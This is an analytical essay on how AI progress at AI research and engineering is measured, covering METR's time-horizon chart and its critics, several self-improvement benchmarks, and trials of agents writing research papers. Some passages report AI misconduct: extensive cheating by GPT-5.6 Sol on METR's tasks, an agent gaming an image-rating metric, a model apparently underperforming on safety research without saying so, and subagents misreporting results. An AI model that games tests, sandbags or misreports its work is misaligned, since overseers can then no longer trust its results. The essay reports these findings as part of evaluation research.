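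The error bars grew accordingly. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR itself called this measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The bottom of that range is more useful than the top, since even 8.5 hours would put Mythos Preview well ahead of the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

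Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and suspected that METR might struggle to build software tasks that could measure it.

METR's November update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour result comes from verifiable tasks. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, but were weaker on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation.

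Twenty-seven hours is close to Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours and far below 100. This may not be a fair test of either forecast, since the new tasks could be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian had warned about this a month earlier. Over the old range, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, but they saw no reason to assume the pattern would hold for longer tasks. Joining old scores to new ones is also risky. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later is a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6.

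### How much the tasks resemble real work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Part of his case comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways in which its tasks are easier than real jobs. A program has to be able to score the answer, so few tasks need a sensible value judgement. The model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. A single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it.

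METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

METR concedes most of this. It says agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when they are scored on the whole of their work instead of by an automatic test. The 30% figure describes models from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones, but the gap remains. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks, far above the minutes that Naam reports for real work at OpenAI and Google. But AI is also getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason not to read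 the chart's hours as hours of ordinary work, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is improving quickly.

His complaint about leaked answers could affect both. Most of the original tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. If newer models remember more of these solutions than older ones did, some of the growth in the horizon comes from memorization rather than skill.

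### The people behind the times

For the original chart, METR had 286 successful human attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. METR also paid bonuses for success and for beating the other testers' times, which gave the engineers a reason to work faster, but nobody knows the net effect.

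Errors like these could move the whole line up or down without changing its slope much. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

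A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. An error in the doubling time would matter far more to a forecast of when AI research will be automated.

ErnestScribbler found one possible source of such a mistake but could not test it without more data from METR. Stronger engineers may have done the harder tasks. If so, the times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and METR has been understating the horizons of recent models and the speed of progress.

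### Half the time, and only on software

After the Mythos result, some commentators worried that AI had "broken" the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the model had run out of hard tasks only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar. At 80%, METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement, and at 95% even more. He thinks generative AI's main weakness is reliability, which a 50% threshold does not address.

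METR says a 99% horizon would be very hard to measure. The invented model in the table above has a four-hour horizon, but its 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. Measuring that would take a large number of tiny tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

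Nguyen and Fithian's results give this some support. When they used the same slope, β, for every model, the formula predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, a model's 80% horizon is always the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two must grow together. Individual models can still depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. Marcus is right that there is no data for 95% and 99%.

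He also points out that the chart covers only software. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing the plot sensibly. METR agrees, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential trends in some other fields. But a time horizon means little in fields where tasks that take people longer are not also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was a poor guide to AI success in understanding video, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

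Even in software, equal jumps on the chart are not always equal gains in ability. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post about benchmarks in general, scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. METR tries to get around this problem by using human time, but only partly succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

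The chart may still be a good record of how capable the AIs are at METR's tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. The statistical model in the reanalysis also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons.

### What a longer horizon means for AI research

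Most AI R&D involves software, so the chart's narrow scope matters less here than it would for predicting the future of nursing or law. The larger problem is that METR's testers don't know the project they are working on. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An engineer who knows the code can be much faster, by as much as ten times according to Naam. At ten times the speed, a 27-hour task would take that engineer less than three hours. This would fit OpenAI's experience that agents succeed a little under half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, and it may explain a good part of the gap between the benchmark and real work.

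A model that fails half the time can still be useful if a computer can check its answers, because a company can run it repeatedly and keep whatever passes. Retries help less when the model keeps failing on the same tasks. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that no number of retries would have raised its success rate there much above two thirds. If attempts were independent, four at even odds would give a 94% chance of at least one success.

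Forecasts of full automation extend the trend far beyond what METR has measured. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is a year of a person's work, or about 2,000 hours. That is a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will reach a year around September 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in the middle of 2030. Requiring 80% success would delay both dates. Nobody has shown that a year is the right threshold. An AI that could finish year-long software projects might still be bad at choosing projects, which is a large part of a researcher's skill.

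Cost is another obstacle that the time horizon leaves out. METR has proposed a second measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI get the same improvement. The AI gets more improvement on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent very roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that did not work.

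Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. Although the task was verifiable and close to real AI research, paying a person was still cheaper beyond a few thousand dollars. Stronger models have come out since, but people were still involved in the work in autumn 2026. Anthropic staff told METR that their research was advancing mainly with AI's help rather than through AI working entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon begin to change.

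## Benchmarks of AI research and engineering with automatic scoring

The NanoGPT speedrun is one of many tests in which an AI agent does an AI R&D task and a program scores the result. These tests are more directly relevant to recursive self-improvement than ordinary coding tests, because an AI company could use a good result to build its next model.

### Three early tests

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering. It has seven tasks, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the model it produces. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. They came out slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

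One of the forecasting models behind the dates in *AI 2027* started with an estimate of when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. METR also included RE-Bench tasks among the longest in its original time-horizon chart, so later progress on them is part of that trend.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. OpenAI used the human leaderboards to work out which medal an agent would have won. The best system in the first tests, o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, earned at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised version with 72 problems, in which competitions from 2025 and 2026 replace ones that had become too easy or uninformative. Agents now get a percentile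 rank among strong AI-written solutions instead of a medal, so the new scores can't be compared with the 16.9%.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AI4AI-Bench* that Kaggle competitions have little to do with self-improvement. People win them by preparing the data cleverly and combining several models, but they take the learning algorithm from a software library, so nothing from the winning entry carries over to the next training run.

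PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, requires an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using their original code. A language model grades each attempt, using a marking scheme of 8,316 items that the papers' authors helped write. The best model in the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. Replication is a large part of a research engineer's job, but PaperBench doesn't test whether an agent can come up with research ideas.

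### Making training code faster

Anthropic asks every model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while ensuring the code still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic does not say what speed-up the same researcher could reach in a week.

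The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speed-up does not mean that Anthropic can now train Claude 52 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world figure. The increase from 3 to 52 is more informative because all the models worked on the same task.

AI agents made much smaller gains on OpenAI's version of the NanoGPT task, in which each agent has one GPU. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for that family of models, GPT-5.5 cut the training time by 2.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol cut it by 9.7% (a 1.1-times speed-up). The best human solution cuts it by 72% (a 3.6-times speed-up).

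So leading models of 2026 could look far better than a skilled researcher on one speed test and far worse than the best human work on another. Beating what one person can do in a few hours is much easier than beating the best solution anyone has found. AI companies have usually optimised their own training code heavily already, so the NanoGPT result is probably the better guide to what a model would add there. But Sol's score was more than three times GPT-5.5's.

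### Two indexes with nearly the same name

OpenAI combines several such tests into an "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. The table gives the four component scores that OpenAI published. Terra and Luna are smaller, cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments | 50% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
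| Writing fast kernels, the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite: turning a raw language model into a useful one in five hours | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Sol beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests, so the improvement does not depend on how OpenAI calculates the index. The index is hard to interpret because OpenAI, though it describes the tests, keeps many of the tasks private and has not published the weights. A simple average of Sol's four scores is 47%, about ten points below its index. Luna's index is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's, even though Luna did worse on three of the tests and only 0.8 points better on the fourth, debugging. Either debugging has nearly all the weight or the index includes something that the table omits.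 That could be MLE-Bench Revised, which OpenAI later listed as part of the same suite.

The debugging test is the closest to a researcher's real work. It uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 78%, which OpenAI still considered too low to indicate "High" capability at AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety framework defines High as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

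No GPT-5.6 model had reached that threshold in July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI made this judgment itself, as with its research-intern goal, but it had little commercial reason to announce the finding early because it brings extra safety obligations.

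The evaluation company Vals AI runs an unrelated test with almost the same name. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* covers 27 models and four tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, 0.5 matches a chosen reference and 1 is the theoretical best. The references vary a great deal in difficulty:

| Task | Starting point | Reference (0.5) | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia, in bits per byte | 2.92 | 1.24, from an existing program | 1.25, Claude Fable 5.2 |
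| Train a small language model, in bits per byte | 1.37 | 0.85, from a 2019 paper | 0.82, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve the harness of a model that grades web apps | 50% | 93.6%, the agreement between two people | 81.5%, GPT-6 Sol |
| Post-train a model to answer finance questions | 35.4% | 59.4%, from another AI model | 44.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Lower is better in the top two rows. Fable 5.2 beat a human result on language-model training, but that result was seven years old and came from a different set-up. Post-training was much harder, and 20 of the 27 models scored zero, meaning they submitted a model no better than the one they started with. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, rejected both because their answers had not improved, and came fourth by submitting the original model with better instructions.

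Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 5 at improving the harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra. Running more trials did not guarantee a good result either. In language-model training, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials and ranked below most of the other models, while Fable 5.1 ran 47 and came fourth.

### Choosing what a model learns from

Post-training involves so many decisions that researchers can't tell from a poor score which of them went wrong. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds everything constant except the training data and a few settings. An agent studies a language model's failures, writes data meant to correct them, sees how the retrained model scores and tries again. It has 16 hours and a $500 training budget. Four agents each tried to improve the same base model on six benchmarks, for a total of 24 runs.

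The Claude Opus 4.8 agent raised the base model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 12% to 46%, but lowered its score on a multilingual version of that test from 7% to 5%. Two of the four agents made the model worse at graduate-level science questions.

Meng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents learn from feedback. In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), a later attempt beat the first one. In 23 runs the agent kept going after its best attempt, and in 18 of those its last attempt was worse than its best. They conclude that agents make useful discoveries but do not improve consistently.

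These figures are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. No later attempt can beat the best one, so an agent that was guessing would also tend to finish below its peak. The typical run had four or five attempts. If these were equally good on average, a later attempt would beat the first about three-quarters of the time by luck, which is more often than the 58% observed. A few runs do look like genuine progress. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15% on a mathematics test for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

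In a side experiment, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 itself. The agent's improvements to the training data raised the score on a coding test from 8% to 21%, but the original model scored 33%. A version with almost no additional training scored 22%, which suggests that some of the loss came from the set-up rather than the data.

### Tuning a run or inventing a better method

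An agent can improve a training run by tuning it, which means changing the numbers that the training algorithm takes as given. The learning rate, for example, sets how far a model's weights move at each step. A better learning rate improves that run, but the next model will often need a different one.

It can also change the algorithm, meaning what the model tries to minimise or how it corrects its errors. For example, researchers have trained many models with Adam, a method from 2014 that adapts the step size separately for each weight. If AI discovered something equally good, every later training run would benefit, including the one that produces the next AI. Chi and colleagues argue that most of the compounding in recursive self-improvement would have to come from such discoveries. Faster code eventually reaches the limits of the chip, and the supply of human text is finite.

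An agent that can edit code freely may still only tune settings. Chi and colleagues cite a study of autoresearch, in which an agent may change anything in a short training script. The agent's edits resembled a search for better settings, and it did worse than two conventional programs designed to do that kind of search.

AI4AI-Bench is meant to distinguish tuning from invention. It contains ten research repositories, each with the code for a different kind of training or model-building method. An agent has four hours with one GPU to improve the method, and can check its ideas with a quick approximate test. It then submits only its code. Chi and colleagues run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. They run the original code in the same way for comparison.

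To compare ten different measures, they put every result on one scale, where 0 is a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 is the result of the original code and 1 is a perfect result. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (perfect − original)

In the preference-optimisation task, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the original code produces a model that scores 42.4% at following instructions. The best agent raised this to 62.2%, closing 34% of the gap to 100%, so the agent's score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34, or about 0.41. Some tasks measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For these the formula uses logarithms, since cutting perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 would otherwise count as 71% of the way to perfection instead of 30%.

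| Task | Original code | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, share solved | 17% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Training an image generator, aesthetic rating | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Removing weights from a language model, perplexity | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |
| Preference optimisation, instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
| Averaging image-recognition models, accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
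| Teaching a small model from a larger one, maths problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning on examples, coding problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |

The average score across 290 attempts was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 0.250, which is a sixth of the way from the original code's score to a perfect score. That fraction understates the system's performance because a perfect score is often impossible. A perplexity of 1, for instance, would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty. Nobody measured what human researchers could do in the same four hours. Comparison with the original code is more informative, and 124 of the attempts (43%) scored below it.

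Chi and colleagues then used a language model to classify what each agent had changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how training was run, such as its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group.

Stronger systems changed the algorithm more often, and they might have scored higher anyway, so this gap does not show that telling an agent to change the algorithm would raise its score. Agents also made such changes more often when they had more time to reason, in 64% of submissions at the highest reasoning setting compared with 8% at the lowest. The average score rose from 0.094 at the lowest setting to 0.196 at the highest.

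The puzzle task accounts for part of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. The agents that solved every puzzle dropped reinforcement learning. Instead, they generated many puzzles, computed the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This method works only where a program can already find the right answer. It would not help a company train a model on problems that nobody knows how to solve, so it is a poor example of a gain that would carry over to the next generation of models.

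In the task of removing weights from a language model, another agent made an impressive change to the original code, which removes them in a single pass. The agent added two rounds of training in which the smaller model learned to imitate the original model, and perplexity fell to about 13. Its first attempt had produced a perplexity of 572, and it traced the failure to a step that overwrote the data for the first layer. A good researcher would also diagnose the fault and change the method, although training a smaller model to imitate a larger one is a well-known technique.

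The agents did least well at fine-tuning on examples and at using a larger model to teach a smaller one, both common in real post-training. This suggests that they make large gains mainly where the existing method has obvious room for improvement. But AI may be able to speed up AI research without inventing anything as important as the Adam optimizer. Anthropic argues that such breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that only tune existing methods could still make a company's research much faster. It is less clear whether each round of improvement would then speed up the next, because a setting that suits one model may be useless for its successor.

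### Building whole systems

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much larger tasks. The six tasks range from pretraining a language model to managing a cluster of chips that serves 28 models. An agent starts with minimal code, has no internet access, and gets between 4 and 12 hours. The benchmark then compares the result with established software on the same hardware.

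In one task, the agent must write the software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, on four GPUs. The evaluator replays real requests from coding agents and calculates how much money the system would have earned per hour. To prevent the agent from gaining speed by damaging the model, the evaluator also checks that the model keeps at least 95% of its accuracy on a test, without telling the agent which test it uses. The agent's software is compared with SGLang, a widely used open-source program built by humans.

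Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, compared with an average of 0.60 for the other ten agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills needed to reach the "singularity", which they define as the point where AI can take full charge of AI development.

The result is remarkable, but that conclusion goes too far. The human-built systems have to work for many models and users, while the agent could design its software for a single model, machine and goal. Engineers who specialised their software in the same way might also beat the general-purpose systems. For reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues adapted a published recipe from a different machine, and no human team spent 12 hours tuning it for this one. People also chose the six goals, so the benchmark does not show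 that Opus 5.5 could decide what to build.

Results from AI4AI-Bench and Singularity-Bench seem to conflict on how good AI is at AI research. Part of the difference is due to the model, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any model tested in AI4AI-Bench. The scales also differ. An agent that matches the existing system scores only 0.1 on AI4AI-Bench, however good that system is. Singularity-Bench mostly rewards building known kinds of system well, which is what current models do best.

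Experts cannot write new tests as fast as models solve them, so Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Forge*, had AI agents turn recent papers into tests. One agent writes the task and the scoring program, another reimplements the paper's method to set a baseline, and a third looks for faults. The agents produced 210 tasks in 18 fields, but many of the tasks, such as estimating the weather from partial observations, have little to do with AI R&D.

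Four models then attempted 120 of the tasks three times each, starting each new attempt with the code and notes from the last. At least one model beat the paper's method on 68 tasks, and in 95% of the successful attempts the model did more than adjust settings. This is better evidence of invention than AI4AI-Bench provides, but the baseline is easier to beat because it is an AI agent's reconstruction of the paper under a limited computing budget, which may fall short of what the original researchers achieved. Counting a task as beaten when any of the four models succeeds also raises the total.

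### Why a score can be wrong

Saturation is already limiting how long these tests stay useful. OpenAI stopped relying on one internal coding test because models were close to the maximum score, and on another because some of its questions turned out to be impossible under the test's conditions. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent full marks once its model matches the version that the original developer released, so the test cannot show whether AI is better at post-training than that developer. Human experts who reviewed RSI-Forge gave it only 3.09 out of 5 on whether a task would leave room for improvement after a single good idea, while the AI reviewers gave it 3.98.

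Contamination is harder to detect. Kaggle competitors publish many of their solutions, so a model may have seen answers to older MLE-bench problems in training. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using only papers from 2026. Zhou and colleagues cut off internet access, which stops an agent from downloading SGLang but not from remembering how it works. This may hardly matter to an AI company, because engineering work is useful even if the model remembered how to do it, but it matters more when someone presents the result as a discovery.

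An agent can also fit its work too closely to the test. In RSIBench-Data, agents chose their best model using the same tasks that decided the final score, so the score did not come from a held-out test. In AI4AI-Bench, the quick and final tests sometimes used the same data, although agents never saw their final score while working.

Reward hacking can ruin a measurement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found so much cheating that it considered none of the resulting time-horizon figures robust. R&D World reports that the horizon was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, as METR usually does, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

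The designers of these benchmarks try to anticipate such tricks. A language model that can see the next word will seem to predict text well, so Zhou and colleagues also make each model complete 500 hidden passages without help. But an agent can also exploit a metric without breaking the rules. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent raised an image generator's aesthetic rating from 5.84 to 17.7. Programs that give such ratings usually learn from people's scores on a ten-point scale, so the agent had probably found images that the program rates too highly, rather than images that people would find much more beautiful.

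Scores can also understate what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on some safety research without disclosing it.

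## Tests of open-ended research

An automatically scored test defines success in advance, but a researcher often has to work out what counts as success. Someone studying why a model misbehaves must choose which explanations to take seriously, decide what evidence would separate them, and notice when an idea has failed. No program can reliably score those choices, so people have to read the result and judge it.

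People and automatic tests can disagree even about ordinary code. According to the post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, METR found that many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests are not good enough to go into the real software.

### Peer review as a test

One way to test open-ended research is to submit AI-written papers to a scientific conference. AI Scientist-v2, built by the company Sakana AI, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 three of its papers went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and its developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare that manuscript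 and answer the reviewers.

These were impressive results for 2025, but acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and mention only the successes. If a weak paper had a one-in-five chance of getting in, a developer who submitted three would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one accepted.

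### Two research questions and six days

Kirgis and Kapoor's team therefore tried what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's answer as conference reviewers. The agent could not look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

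The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, "Personas", examines whether researchers can split a language model's stable habits of behaviour into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as clinical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the incoming data change. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when a change made the predictions worse.

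Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of API credits for its own reasoning, a separate GPU budget, web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. They could delegate work to subagents, including one that reviewed drafts and saw only the finished paper. They could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The original authors rejected both papers:

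| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, from 1 to 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Quality, from 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Originality, from 1 to 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of API budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper and the original | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The TabPFN agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings to detect harmful changes and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called this "proof by example".

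The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The Personas agent made a potentially interesting discovery about how training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

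### Where the agents went wrong

The agents settled on an approach much too early. The team had seen this in pilot runs and tried to prevent it by making the agents wait 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent decided they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. After five hours it had a basic positive result from the first method, and it ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dismissed all of them within fourteen hours.

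It dismissed them based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a failure is often a reason to run a bigger experiment. The agents also tried their most ambitious ideas first and discarded each after a hasty test, so they ended up with the least interesting ones.

The agents had the resources to do better. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour because they learned from human writing but work at a very different speed. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, and testers had to tell it to continue each time.

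The agents also made little use of the good criticism they received. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and got a "weak reject" every time. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, Africa complained that the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, and the agent's own final review included the same criticism. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

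Both papers also ran onto a tenth page despite instructions to stay within nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The logs showed no significant reward hacking, although seven of the eleven colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick their results. The agents started with exciting claims but dropped them when the experiments did not support them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

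### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper a third of the time would fail twice in a row 44% of the time. The low scores and the detailed logs are better evidence, because they show the same mistakes in both runs.

The team saw some of the same mistakes when it repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. According to the team, Sol also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The team does not report a grade from the paper's authors for this run. Sol did find a dataset with real changes in the data, a clear improvement. Its budgeting failed in the opposite way, as it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused.

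The OpenClaw bug may have done more harm than Kirgis and colleagues suggest. It crashed the Personas agent five times and the TabPFN agent fourteen times, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory. They argue that this made little difference because the two papers were about equally bad. That argument is weak with only two runs, and the agent that crashed more got the lower score. The bug could explain some of the forgotten instructions, but not why Sol made similar mistakes in a different harness.

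The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, a view they disclose. These biases could have lowered a borderline score, but they are unlikely to have reduced good papers to scores of 1 and 2, especially since the agents' own reviewers also rejected the papers.

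A bigger weakness is that nobody gave a skilled researcher the same six days for comparison. The original papers took months and far more GPU time. The study's reply is that the graders objected to the choice of experiments and data, not to the amount of work, and that the agents left much of their budget unspent. That is convincing for the two main runs but less so for Sol, which ran out of money before it could properly test its best idea.

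In the survey, the team's colleagues gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were no great surprise. But nine of the eleven expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix. The agents did better at engineering than most of them expected.

Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

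### METR's tests of judgement

METR has since tested newer models on smaller pieces of open-ended work. In the same November 2026 update that found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR staff then scored. Designing evaluations is real AI R&D, since a company needs good ones to know whether a change has improved its model.

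Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can be competent enough to pass without being useful to METR. On that reading, models have improved a good deal at designing evaluations but still cannot replace the people who do it.

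In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical questions rarely have agreed answers, so a model has to recognise a good argument without being able to check its conclusion. Researchers need a similar skill to decide which results to believe.

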